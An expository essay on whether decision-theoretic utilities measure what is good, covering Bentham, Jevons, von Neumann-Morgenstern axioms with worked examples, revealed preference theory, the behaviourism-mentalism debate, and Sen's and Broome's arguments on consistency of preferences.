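# From Utility to Value: Can the Utilities of Decision Theory Say What Is Good?

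## What a utility is in decision theory, and what it has meant in ethics

Utility is a central term in both decision theory and ethics, but they use it differently. Decision theory studies how people choose, or should choose, among options whose results are often uncertain. There, a utility is a number that represents a person's preferences, which are how the person ranks the options, all things considered. Options ranked higher get higher numbers. In ethics, the word goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its modern form, and has concerned how good things are.

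Decision theory and ethics meet wherever someone treats people's preferences as a measure of what is good. A health service may rank treatments by the risks patients would run to get them, and an economist may judge a tax by what people would pay to avoid it. A philosopher may hold that the best outcome is the one with the largest total of well-being (how good a life is for the person living it) and then use preferences to measure that well-being. Each draws a conclusion about value from the kind of number decision theorists use. Economists and philosophers have disagreed since the middle of the twentieth century about whether this inference is legitimate and what further assumptions it needs.

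Part of the trouble is that "utility" has several meanings. Bentham used it for a thing's tendency to produce benefit or happiness, while modern economists use it for a number representing preferences. It is also common in welfare economics, and by now in philosophy, to use the word for both that number and a person's good. Below, utility without quotation marks always means the number.

### From usefulness to a number

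In plain English "utility" means usefulness, as in the Australian "ute", a useful vehicle (Broome 1999, *'Utility'*). Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, first published in 1789, narrowed the word to one sort of usefulness: "that property in any object, whereby it tends to produce benefit", pleasure or happiness, which he took to be the same thing. In this sense an umbrella has utility because it tends to benefit the person it keeps dry. Bentham's principle of utility approves or disapproves of an action by its tendency to increase or diminish the happiness of those concerned. He needed no argument to get from utility to value, since he had defined one by the other. Late in life, according to the encyclopedia article *Utility*, he called it an unfortunately chosen word.

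The economist William Stanley Jevons brought the word "utility" into economics in 1871 with *The Theory of Political Economy*. He quoted Bentham's definition and accepted it on the condition that a person's own will be the only test of what is useful to that person. On this view, anything people desire and work for has utility for them, because economics treats people as they are. A few pages later, though, he identified utility with the addition to a person's happiness, the sum of the pleasure created and the pain prevented. These ideas differ, because people can want something and work hard for it without being any happier once they have it. Jevons wrote as though this never happened. He also applied the word to the person's feelings rather than to the object, and according to Broome, later economists went on to use "utility" to mean the person's own good.

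Jevons treated utility as a quantity because he wanted to describe how it changes with the amount of a commodity. A quart of water a day keeps a person alive, a few more gallons are useful for cooking and washing, and beyond that extra water hardly matters. He therefore distinguished a commodity's total utility from its "final degree of utility", the rate at which utility grows as the amount increases (du/dx in calculus; economists now say "marginal utility"). Such a rate makes sense only if differences in utility have sizes. Herfeld, in *What We Learn and Do Not Learn from Ivan Moscati’s Historical Account*, reports Moscati's finding that Jevons and his contemporaries thought of measurement as counting units, and believed that units of utility could be counted, at least in principle.

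Nobody found a unit of utility, and around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto showed how to do without one. He also coined "ophelimity" for a thing's power to satisfy a desire, legitimate or not, and kept "utility" for what objectively benefits someone. An addictive drug could then have high ophelimity and no utility. The distinction was a good one, but it did not catch on. Fisher (1918), in *Is "Utility" the Most Suitable Term for the Concept It is Used to Denote?*, listed ten names for what is now called marginal utility and found none satisfactory. A. C. Pigou, a founder of welfare economics, proposed "desiredness" because nobody could read an ethical claim into it. Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, quotes a passage in which Pigou wrote that the money people will offer for a thing measures how strongly they desire it and does not directly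 measure the satisfaction they will get from it.

Economists kept the word "utility" but changed its meaning. Since Pareto, and especially since John Hicks's *Value and Capital* (1939), they have treated a person's utility function only as a convenient mathematical representation of preferences. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives two reasons for the change. It freed economics from an outdated psychology of pleasure, and it replaced something known only by introspection with something observable in public behaviour (if choices do reveal preferences, which Harsanyi doubted in some cases). A utility of this kind is ordinal, meaning that it represents only the order of a person's preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and 1000, 2 and −5 represent it just as well, because the sizes of the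 gaps between the numbers have no meaning.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made the differences between utilities meaningful again, using preferences among gambles instead of pleasure. Frank Ramsey had done this in the 1920s, but few people noticed.

### Building a scale from gambles

Call a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability, a prospect. A certain outcome is a prospect too, with probability 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among prospects satisfy a few axioms, then there are numbers for the outcomes such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. (To find the expected utility, multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add up the results.) Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a standard list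 of four axioms. In terms of preference they are:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the person prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who likes a first prospect at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, likes the first at least as much as the third.
- Independence: if the person prefers one prospect to another, then mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both leaves that preference as it was.
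- Continuity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is good enough to be preferred to B, and some other gamble between A and C is bad enough that B is preferred to it.

The proof must also assume that people treat a gamble whose prizes are further gambles as equivalent to the simple gamble with the same overall odds.

Suppose a woman is indifferent between 20 more years of life for certain and a gamble that gives her 40 more years with probability 0.7 and immediate death otherwise. We can set u(0) = 0 for immediate death and u(40) = 1 for 40 more years. Any two numbers would do, as long as the outcome she prefers gets the larger one. Because she is indifferent between 20 years and the gamble, the utility of 20 years must equal the gamble's expected utility, so u(20) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

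The axioms guarantee that there is exactly one such number. Continuity is the main reason there is at least one. A person who would accept no risk of death, however small, to get 40 years instead of 20 would violate continuity, and no probability would make that person indifferent between the gamble and the 20 years. There cannot be two such numbers, because if the woman were indifferent between 20 years and the gamble at both 0.7 and 0.75, transitivity would make her indifferent between the two gambles. But the axioms imply that she prefers the one with the higher chance of 40 years.

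The scale also works for gambles that nobody asked her about, because one can replace their outcomes with gambles she finds equally good. Take a prospect that gives 20 years with probability 0.5 and death otherwise. She is indifferent between 20 years and a 0.7 chance of 40 years with death otherwise, so by independence one can substitute that gamble for the 20 years. She then faces a 0.5 chance of a 0.7 chance of 40 years, which is a 0.35 chance of 40 years and otherwise death. The utility of the prospect is therefore 0.35, which is also its expected utility, 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress, there is no mystery in this, since it is just repeated substitution followed by the ordinary multiplication and addition of probabilities. One consequence that can be checked is that she must prefer an even chance of 20 or 40 years, which has an expected utility of 0.85, to a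 gamble with a 0.8 chance of 40 years and a 0.2 chance of death.

The scale also covers outcomes better or worse than its two endpoints. If she is indifferent between 40 years for certain and a 0.8 chance of 60 years (with death otherwise), then 60 years has a utility of 1/0.8, or 1.25. An outcome she thinks worse than death gets a negative number. Setting death at zero is therefore a convention and doesn't imply that death is neutral.

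Now suppose someone else builds a scale v from the same preferences with different endpoints, say v(0) = 10 and v(40) = 60. For 20 years this gives 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45. In general, an outcome x that she ranks level with a u(x) chance of 40 years must satisfy

v(x) = u(x) × v(40) + (1 − u(x)) × v(0) = [v(40) − v(0)] × u(x) + v(0).

The expression in square brackets is a positive constant, and v(0) is another constant. So any second scale that works by expected values comes from the first by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a constant. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. Conversely, any positive affine transformation of the first scale preserves the ranking of prospects. Multiplying every utility by 50 and adding 10, for instance, does the same to every expected utility, so the ranking doesn't change,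 whereas squaring the utilities can change it.

| | u | 50u + 10 | u² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate death | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 more years for certain | 0.7 | 45 | 0.49 |
| 40 more years for certain | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Expected value of the gamble (0.7 chance of 40 years) | 0.7 | 45 | 0.7 |

Squaring the numbers keeps the three outcomes in the right order, so the squares still work as an ordinal scale. But the gamble then has a higher expected value than 20 certain years, even though she is indifferent between the two.

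The first two scales have the same ratios of differences. Going from death to 20 years covers 0.7 of the distance on one and 35 of 50 points on the other, so on both scales that step is 7/3 as large as the step from 20 years to 40. A scale that fixes such ratios is called cardinal, a sense of the word that Herfeld notes Paul Samuelson brought into economics. Ratios of the numbers themselves are meaningless as facts about the woman, because they differ between the scales. Twenty years has 70% of the utility of 40 years on the first scale and 75% on the second.

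People often violate the axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais described a common pattern of choice that breaks one of them, and laboratory experiments later confirmed the pattern. Other experiments, between the 1960s and the 1980s, found that different methods of eliciting a person's utilities gave inconsistent results, so the woman's 0.7 might well have been a different number if she had been asked another way. Defenders can reply that the axioms describe a rational person, not an average one, but even then completeness is doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think that rationality constrains the judgements a person has but doesn't require a judgement on every pair of options. The usual fallback, due to Richard Jeffrey, requires only that the person could fill in the missing preferences without breaking the other axioms.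 A person with such gaps has a family of possible utility scales rather than a single one.

### The preference comes first

The woman's utility of 0.7 for 20 years was derived from her indifference and does not explain it. All von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utilities are defined this way: an option has a higher utility because the person prefers it, not the other way round. Harsanyi insists that preferences explain what people do, and that modern economics could be restated, though less conveniently, without mentioning utility. Because VNM utilities are derived from preferences, they can't explain why a person wants something, whereas utility in Jevons's sense, an amount of happiness, can offer an explanation, which may be true or false.

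Knowing that u(20) = 0.7, an observer can predict that the woman will choose 20 years for certain over an even chance of 40. The prediction rests on her answer about one gamble and the assumption that her answers are consistent. The utility is shorthand for these, so it doesn't explain her choice, though it may seem to. Something in her mind, perhaps a strength of desire, may produce the whole pattern of answers, and the numbers may happen to track it. That is a psychological hypothesis that needs separate evidence.

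Utilities don't justify preferences either. If asked why she would demand a 70% chance of 40 years before giving up a certain 20, she might say that she wants to see her children grown and expects little from her eighties. Those are reasons, and one can argue with them. If she said instead that 40 years is only ten-sevenths as high on her scale as 20 years, she would be restating the preference she was asked to defend, using a scale with arbitrary endpoints.

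### One word for two things

Confusion arises when a writer defines utility by preference, as economists do, and then uses the word for a person's good. The definition by itself causes no confusion. The philosopher John Broome has complained about this shift in meaning for decades. He first did so in print in *Utility* (1991), when few philosophers used the word in both ways, and *Lessons from economics* describes the damage he thinks the practice has done since.

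He points out that economists judge policies with a "social welfare function", a formula that combines everyone's utilities into an overall evaluation. They call the formula "utilitarian" when it simply adds the utilities up. Utilitarianism is a doctrine about the sum of people's well-being, so "utility" in that formula must mean well-being. Elsewhere in economics, in consumer theory or game theory, "utility" means the number that represents preferences, and that number need not measure how well anyone's life goes. A reader who meets the word in both places will easily conclude that whatever people prefer is better for them, which may be true but needs an argument.

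Broome thinks the worse mistake comes with cardinal utility. It is constructed so that a person who satisfies the axioms is neutral about risk to utility, finding a sure 0.5 exactly as attractive as an even chance of 0 or 1. If "utility" is read as "good", it seems to follow that the person is also neutral about risk to their own good. That is a substantial and disputable claim, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, and here it rests only on the double meaning of "utility". His main example is John Harsanyi, the economist who did most to connect VNM utilities with utilitarian ethics. Harsanyi argued in 1975 that a VNM function does more than record attitudes to risk because, "as its name shows, it is a utility function", and so measures how much importance a person attaches to various goals. But the function's name can't show that. Kenneth Arrow had already pointed out in 1951 that one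 could square the VNM scale and describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. He thought the VNM scale was the convenient one for stating the laws of choice under risk, but saw no special ethical significance in it.

Broome proposes dropping the word "utility" from ethics, since English already has "good", "well-being", "benefit" and "better for". The economist Amartya Sen replied in the same journal with *Utility* (1991), and Broome answered in *A Reply to Sen* (1991). Sen uses the word more freely. In his books, as Benicourt quotes them, "utility" has several meanings that belong to different versions of utilitarianism: pleasure or happiness in Bentham's version, the fulfilment of desire in later ones, or some representation of a person's choices. Benicourt disputes this history, quoting Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick to show that all three took happiness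 as their standard and none replaced it with the fulfilment of desire. She suspects Sen of confusing the utility that economists use to describe behaviour with the utility that utilitarians use to judge it.

Sen is surely right that the word has had many meanings, and a writer who announces one of them and sticks to it does no harm. Broome can accept this, because he objects to changing the meaning between premise and conclusion. Harsanyi's remark about the name is a clear instance, though Broome adds that Harsanyi had a much better argument available for the same conclusion. The habit has spread. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, in an influential 2009 paper on helping the worse off, take "utility" to be how well a person's life is going and also assume that it behaves as VNM utility does. The two properties may go together here too, but someone has to show that they do.

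### From the number to the good

One way round the problem is to apply the axioms to something other than preferences, which the mathematics allows. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, taking the idea from Broome's *Weighing goods* (1991), state the axioms for betterness, the relation "better than", either for one person or overall. If what is better for the woman satisfies the axioms, then there is a scale that represents her good by expected values, and it need not match the scale of her preferences. Perhaps 20 years is exactly as good for her as a 0.6 chance of 40, but she requires a 0.7 chance because operating theatres frighten her. Then 20 years has the value 0.6 on the scale of her good and 0.7 on the scale of her preferences, and both are correct.

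This helps less than one might hope, because the theorem turns a ranking into numbers without explaining where the ranking comes from. To write down the 0.6, someone must already know how good the gamble is for her. A utility that represents betterness therefore can't explain why one thing is better than another, just as a utility that represents preference can't explain why she prefers it. The axioms also need a new defense for betterness. For instance, Jeffrey's fallback for completeness concerns gaps in her preferences that a person could fill by making up her mind, and it isn't obvious that she could fill a gap in what is good the same way.

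Inferring value from behaviour therefore takes several separate steps. Suppose the woman consents to an operation that offers a 0.75 probability of 40 years, when refusing it would leave her with a certain 20. Her signature is a choice, but to treat it as a preference for the operation, we must assume that she understood the odds, saw the options as the surgeon does, and was not just deferring to the surgeon.

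Even if she does prefer the operation, her preference doesn't settle whether it is better for her, or why. It might be better because a good life consists in getting what one wants, or because she is a reliable judge of something else, such as her future happiness. It also might not be better for her.

Even if she ranks every prospect by how good it is for her, her preferences give only an order of goodness. That order alone does not imply that her first 20 years contain 7/3 as much good as the next 20, because she would give the same answers if she valued all 40 years equally but disliked gambling with them.

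Suppose a second patient is indifferent between 20 certain years and an even chance of 40 years or immediate death, so that u(20) = 0.5 for him. There is only enough of a drug to give one of the two patients 20 more years instead of immediate death. On their own scales, she would gain 0.7 and he would gain 0.5, but this doesn't show that she would benefit more. Both scales run from 0 to 1 only because whoever built them set death at 0 and 40 years at 1. Although Harsanyi proved a theorem about adding such numbers, comparing the patients' gains requires information that their answers don't contain.

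## What a choice shows about a preference

The step from choice to preference looks like the smallest of those between the woman's signature and her good. Some economists deny that there is a step, because they treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern in what a person chooses. This view goes back to Paul Samuelson, who set out in 1938 to rid the theory of consumer demand of its last references to utility. He started from consumers' purchases, whereas Pareto and Hicks, though they had given up measuring pleasure, still started from a ranking in the consumer's head that nobody could observe.

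### Samuelson's shopper

Samuelson needed only a rule of consistency: if a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded a second, she doesn't buy the second when she could afford the first. Suppose a loaf costs £1 and a bottle of wine £2, and she spends £20 on 4 loaves and 8 bottles. She could have had 8 loaves and 4 bottles for £16. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends £20 on 8 loaves and 4 bottles, although last week's shopping would now cost only £16. She has broken the rule, and if she prefers what she buys to any cheaper bundle, no single ranking fits both weeks.

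In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to longer chains of purchases and showed that a shopper who follows it buys as if she were maximising a utility function. Sydney Afriat later showed how to construct such a function from a finite record of purchases. Economists call this approach revealed preference theory.

Manski and Mullahy (2026) point out in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* that even if a person is rational and knows exactly what each option will bring, a single choice shows only that she likes the chosen option at least as much as the others available. If a diner orders fish from a menu that also has lamb and risotto, her choice doesn't show how she ranks lamb against risotto, or whether she prefers fish to lamb or likes them equally. A full ranking takes many choices, including some she will never face, so revealed preference theorists often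 count what a person would choose as well as what she does choose.

### Summary or state of mind

Behaviourists hold that preferences and utilities merely summarise a person's actual or hypothetical choices, while mentalists hold that they describe states of mind that help produce those choices. A behaviourist takes u(20) = 0.7 to record only which gambles the woman would accept in place of 20 certain years, but a mentalist thinks it also describes how she regards those years. Okasha (2015) writes in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that philosophers are typically mentalists and economists behaviourists.

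Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict behaviourism in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that a claim about evidence doesn't settle what a theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories concern the people who used them. An economist could likewise accept only choices as evidence and still treat them as evidence of something else, as the word "revealed" in "revealed preference" suggests.

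Their own argument for mentalism starts from the fact that our best theories of decision contain something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs. They argue that researchers in any normal science provisionally accept as real whatever must exist for their best theories to be true, as physicists did with the Higgs boson before anyone had detected it. Economics is a normal science, so economists should do the same with preferences. And the role of a preference is to move someone to act, so anything that plays this role shows at least a sign of being a mental state.

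A behaviourist will resist the comparison with the Higgs boson. Physicists also calculate with a ring's centre of mass, which lies in the empty middle, but nobody looks for an extra object there. The centre of mass summarises where the ring's matter is, and a preference might summarise choices in the same way. Dietrich and List's better argument is that different explanations of the same choice lead us to expect different behaviour in other situations. Someone who takes the smaller slice of cake may be polite or on a diet. If she is polite, she will probably take the larger slice when she is alone, and she will explain her choice differently from a dieter if we ask her about it.

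Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, takes the economists' side. In ordinary life we explain why someone drank coffee by saying that she wanted some. But she might have left the coffee if she had been running late, or if there had not been enough for her flatmate. To make all her choices consistent, the decision theorist must credit her with a much more specific preference, for coffee on a morning when she isn't late, there is enough left for her flatmate, and so on. Thoma doubts that people have such elaborate attitudes, even when they act for good reasons. People also choose from habit and on impulse, and researchers have applied the theory successfully to rats and pigeons. A theory that doesn't mention the causes of choice can cover all of these cases.

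Mentalists can answer that a preference need not be a thought. It may be whatever in the coffee drinker leads her to choose coffee on some mornings and decline it on others. This makes mentalism easier to believe, but leaves very little content in the claim that she has a preference.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that preferences are total comparative evaluations, meaning that to prefer one option to another is to judge it better in light of everything one considers relevant. Someone who would enjoy a concert more may still prefer to visit a friend in hospital because she promised to and the promise matters to her. Her preference already takes account of her enjoyment, the promise and the price of the ticket, and is not a separate urge that competes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from a similar definition,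 that preferring one option to another means considering it more desirable or more worthy of choice.

Okasha thinks the right reading depends on what decision theory is for. He favours mentalism for describing people but thinks behaviourism is indispensable for the normative task of saying how they should choose. The descriptive claim is easy to accept, since an attitude can cause a choice but a summary of choices can't. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) replies for the behaviourists that explanations need not cite causes, and that a theory can also explain by unifying the phenomena it covers.

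The normative half is more surprising, but a point in Thoma's handbook chapter on decision theory helps explain it. If utilities only represent preferences, a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms already maximises expected utility whenever she acts on them, and a person whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function to maximise. The instruction to maximise can then only mean that one should have preferences that satisfy the axioms. If utility is instead a real strength of desire, maximising its expected amount is a further requirement, and its defenders must explain why a rational person should meet it. A theorist who wants to rely on the axioms alone therefore has a reason to prefer the behaviourist reading.

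But that reading also weakens the advice. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the objection that if preferences just are choices, the theory can't restrict what anyone does in a new situation, because whatever they pick will count as what they preferred. In any case, "normative" in this debate concerns rationality, and a person can be perfectly rational in this sense while pursuing something worthless.

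### Why Romeo drank the poison

Hausman's best-known example against revealed preference theory is Romeo, who poisons himself beside Juliet's body. Juliet was only drugged and would soon have woken up, so Romeo could have had a life with her, and he chose death. Nobody would conclude that he preferred death to a life with Juliet. He thought that she was dead, and so he thought that the only life open to him was one without her. The general argument runs as follows:

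1. What people choose depends on what they believe about their options as well as on how they rank the outcomes.
2. Two people who rank the outcomes differently may therefore do the same thing, if their beliefs differ in a way that makes up for it.
3. The act does not show which beliefs the person has.
4. So the act alone does not show how the person ranks the outcomes.

At least three combinations fit what Romeo did.

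| What Romeo believes | How he ranks the outcomes, best first | What he does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Juliet is dead and the vial holds poison | Life with Juliet, death, life without her | Drinks |
| Juliet is alive and the vial holds poison | Death, life with Juliet, life without her | Drinks |
| Juliet is asleep and the vial holds the same harmless drug | Life with Juliet, life without her, death | Drinks |

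Degrees of belief cause the same trouble. The woman consented to an operation that, according to her surgeon, offered a 0.75 chance of 40 more years. On her scale, the operation's expected utility equals the chance of success she believed it had, so her consent shows only that u(20) is below that chance. If she believed the surgeon, u(20) is below 0.75. But if she thought the surgeon's estimate too low and put the chance at 0.95, u(20) might be 0.9, in which case she would have refused had she believed the surgeon.

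A behaviourist can reply that one choice is never enough, but a larger pattern of choices will separate beliefs from preferences. Ramsey worked out how to derive both from a person's choices among bets. Thoma lists what such a derivation has to assume: that choices mostly reflect preferences, that the person mostly obeys the axioms, and that the resulting probabilities and utilities are the person's actual beliefs and desires. No amount of betting can establish the last assumption. Suppose a football fan is indifferent between winning £10 if her team wins and winning £10 if it loses. She may think the two results equally likely, or she may think a win twice as likely but value money twice as much after a defeat, when she needs cheering up. If she values every sum twice as much after a defeat, she will make exactly the same bets on the match in either case. To choose between these explanations,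 we have to assume something about her mind, for instance that the result doesn't change how much she values money.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that beliefs matter but argues that the theory can accommodate them. A revealed preference theorist can describe the options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs, and still treat preference as choice among the options so described. Described this way, Romeo chose death over life without Juliet, which is what he preferred. Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, a patient with pneumonia who asks for drug B because he wrongly believes that it works better than drug A. His choice suggests a preference for B if the options are described by the drugs' names, but in terms Ron would accept, he chose the more effective drug over the less effective one.

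The repair works for these cases, but it requires the theorist to find out what Ron believes, which his choice of B doesn't reveal. Ron may also believe that B comes in blue tablets, and the theorist has to decide whether to mention that. Thoma includes a feature if believing in it affects what Ron would choose. Critics answer that anyone who separates the features that influence Ron's choice from those that don't is already studying his motives.

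Guala, in *Preferences*, rejects both of the usual readings and takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes. This fits Romeo, who was disposed to die if he believed Juliet dead. Games are harder for a behaviourist because the outcome depends on what several people do, so no single player chooses it. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, concludes that choices can't define the payoffs in a game.

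### Sympathy and commitment

Even if we know what a person believes and how she ranks her options, we may not know whether she gains by getting what she chose. Amartya Sen argued this in *Rational Fools* (1977), an essay on how economics depicts human motives. He distinguished sympathy, where other people's welfare affects one's own, from commitment, where one acts for a reason other than one's own welfare. A woman who feels ill when she reads a report about torture has sympathy with the victims, and she makes her own life better too by helping to stop it. Another woman is not distressed by the report, but she thinks torture is wrong and gives up her weekends to campaign against it. She acts from commitment and may well be worse off for it.

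Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got it. This would be a fair answer if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because the other's pleasure pleased him. But his anger suggests that he would have taken it out of good manners while wanting the large one. An economist who inferred the first boy's welfare from his choice would agree with the second boy.

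People often feel good about doing what they think is right, but this doesn't show that they act from sympathy or self-interest rather than commitment. In Harsanyi's example, parents may be happy to make sacrifices for their children, but their own happiness is a secondary consideration. Sen asks what a person would do if the act stopped being best for them. Parents who would make the same sacrifice anyway act from commitment, even if they enjoy it. If we insist that they must be better off because they chose the sacrifice, we make the link between choice and welfare true by definition, and we then learn nothing from their choice about how their lives are going.

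Sen says that commitment can involve choosing against one's preferences. Hausman disagrees, because he takes a preference to be a total evaluation, which already includes whatever duties the person recognises. On his view, the campaigner prefers to spend her weekends campaigning. They differ largely over what "preference" means, and on either meaning, what she does can differ from what is good for her. She can choose against her preferences if they rank options by her own welfare, and she can prefer something that is worse for her if they rank options all things considered.

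How much this matters depends on the choice. Sen thought commitment mattered little for much everyday shopping but more for work and public goods. Suppose a million people would each pay £10 to save a forest that none of them will ever visit. An economist may record this as £10 million of benefit to them. That may be roughly right for those who love the thought of the forest. Others may think it would be wrong to cut the forest down, and their £10 is closer to a vote than to a measure of what they would gain. Their willingness to pay may still be an excellent reason to save the forest, but not because saving it would benefit them.

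### What either reading leaves for ethics

If a utility only summarises behaviour, it is unclear why it should matter morally how high it is. A firm that buys consistently and a pigeon that pecks consistently both have utility functions in this sense, but few people think it good in itself for a firm to get more of what it buys. If it matters that the woman gets what she chooses, it must be because of something about her that the firm lacks and that the summary of her choices leaves out.

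Behaviourists can reply that people are entitled to run their own lives. That is a good reason to let the woman decide about her operation, but it hardly helps the official who must give a scarce drug to one of two patients. Behaviourists can also say that choices are evidence of what benefits people, but then the benefit is what matters, and someone has to say what it is. Gul and Pesendorfer use normative economics only to assess whether an arrangement is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could get more of what they choose without someone else getting less. Even to use this modest test, we need a reason to think that people gain when they get what they would choose.

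Mentalists can at least point to an attitude that might matter, but they disagree about which one. Thoma notes that preferring an outcome can mean liking it more, desiring it more strongly, or judging it better all things considered, and each suggests a different connection with value. Liking suggests that value comes from the woman's enjoyment, and desire suggests that it comes from her getting what she wants. A judgement that an outcome is better can be mistaken, and it seems odd to suppose that making the judgement makes it true.

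Dietrich and List's version, which requires only that something in her plays the role of moving her to act, is almost as little help here as behaviourism, because fears and cravings also move people to act. The woman's dread of operating theatres and her hope of seeing her children grown are equally real states of mind, and both went into her 0.7. A mentalist can tell them apart, but still needs an argument about which of them bears on her good.

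## Whether consistent preferences already presuppose values

The woman's dread of operating theatres need not trouble a decision theorist, because the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern how her preferences fit together. They apply whether a preference comes from fear or hope, and whether or not it is wise. If rational preferences need only be consistent in this way, decision theorists can advise people without any view about what is good. In the early 1990s, Sen and Broome each argued that nobody can judge whether preferences are consistent without relying on something the axioms leave out.

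### Hume's view and its moderate version

David Hume wrote in 1740 that it is not contrary to reason for a man to let the whole world perish rather than have his finger scratched, or to choose his own lesser good over his greater. He thought a preference could be unreasonable only if it was accompanied by a false judgement, and that even then, strictly speaking, the judgement was at fault. He would have said that Ron, the pneumonia patient who asked for the worse drug, was wrong about the drugs but not wrong to want to get better.

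Broome, in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), calls anyone who thinks that no preference can be irrational a Humean. An extreme Humean adds no further condition, while a moderate Humean thinks that a person can't rationally hold some sets of preferences together, even if each preference would be acceptable alone. Hume recognised that preferences about means should follow preferences about ends. For example, a traveller who cares only about arriving early, and knows which train is faster, can't rationally prefer the slower one. Moderate Humeans also require preferences to be consistent. The simplest consistency requirement is transitivity, and they generally take the others from the axioms of decision theory.

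On this view, a decision theorist can advise a miser and a saint with the same formula, without having to rank their aims. Some philosophers, notably Derek Parfit, reject Humeanism because they think certain desires are irrational on their own. Sen's and Broome's arguments instead start from consistency, which moderate Humeans do require.

### The last apple and the invitation to tea

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell from a set of choices alone whether it is consistent. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

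In one of his examples, a dinner guest sees a single apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but she doesn't want to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. She chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and the same apple over nothing in the second, so she is inconsistent by Samuelson's rule, even though she is only being polite.

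Two statements contradict each other if they can't both be true, but acts are neither true nor false. A guest's act of taking an apple can conflict with an act of leaving one only if the two acts express something, such as a view about which is better. An observer therefore can't find a conflict without already knowing what the guest was trying to do.

In Sen's other example, a distant acquaintance invites a man to tea. He goes if the only other option is staying home, but stays home if the acquaintance also offers him cocaine. Adding an option that he doesn't take has reversed his choice between the other two. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain how this can happen without any change in his preferences. Suppose he ranks tea in a house without cocaine first, then staying home, then tea in a house where people use cocaine, and cocaine last. Before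 the offer of cocaine, accepting the invitation might lead to either sort of tea, but afterwards it can lead only to the sort he ranks below staying home.

A revealed preference theorist who describes options to fit the chooser's beliefs, as Thoma recommends, can deal with the tea example. The apple example is harder because the guest learns nothing new about the apple. Adding a second apple changes only whether it would be rude to take the first.

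Bossert and Suzumura handle manners by adding a norm to the theory. They represent a norm as a list of pairs (S, w), each meaning that the person may not take w from the menu S. The guest's norm has one pair, which prohibits taking the apple from {nothing, apple}. An observer deletes whatever the norm prohibits from each menu, then checks whether a single ranking accounts for the person's choices among the remaining options. On the short menu only "nothing" remains, so her choice there reveals no preference. On the long menu all the options remain, and she takes an apple. A ranking that puts the apple above "nothing" fits both choices. If the list is empty, the test is the same as the ordinary one.

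This works well if the observer knows the norm beforehand. But Bossert and Suzumura place no restriction on where norms come from, and require only that something on each menu be permissible. If an observer could pick the norm after seeing the choices, any record of choices would count as consistent, because the observer could list as prohibited everything the person didn't take from each menu. Bossert and Suzumura don't recommend arbitrary norms, but their formula can't exclude them, so someone who knows something about the guest's manners has to do it.

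Sen's argument is therefore a problem for behaviourists, who hoped to do without such knowledge. A moderate Humean can accept it, because she applies the consistency requirements to preferences rather than acts. Sen mentions objectives, values and norms as the missing element, but he doesn't say it must be a standard of good. The guest's objectives may be entirely her own. Even if her rule about last apples were silly, her choices would make just as much sense to anyone who knew she followed it.

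Another way to clear the guest of inconsistency is to deny that she had the same option twice. Taking the last apple is one outcome and taking one of two apples is another, and she ranks taking no apple between them. Decision theorists often distinguish outcomes in this way, and Broome asked where such distinctions would end.

### Maurice's holidays

Broome's example is Maurice, who has the following preferences about how to spend a holiday.

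| Options | Maurice prefers | His reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home or Rome | Home | Visiting cities bores him |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Staying home would be cowardly |

He sees nothing cowardly in going to Rome instead of the mountains, since that is a cultured thing to do. His preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, but each of his reasons is intelligible. His defense is that there are really four outcomes, and that his ranking of them is transitive: "home when offered Rome" first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and "home when offered mountaineering" last.

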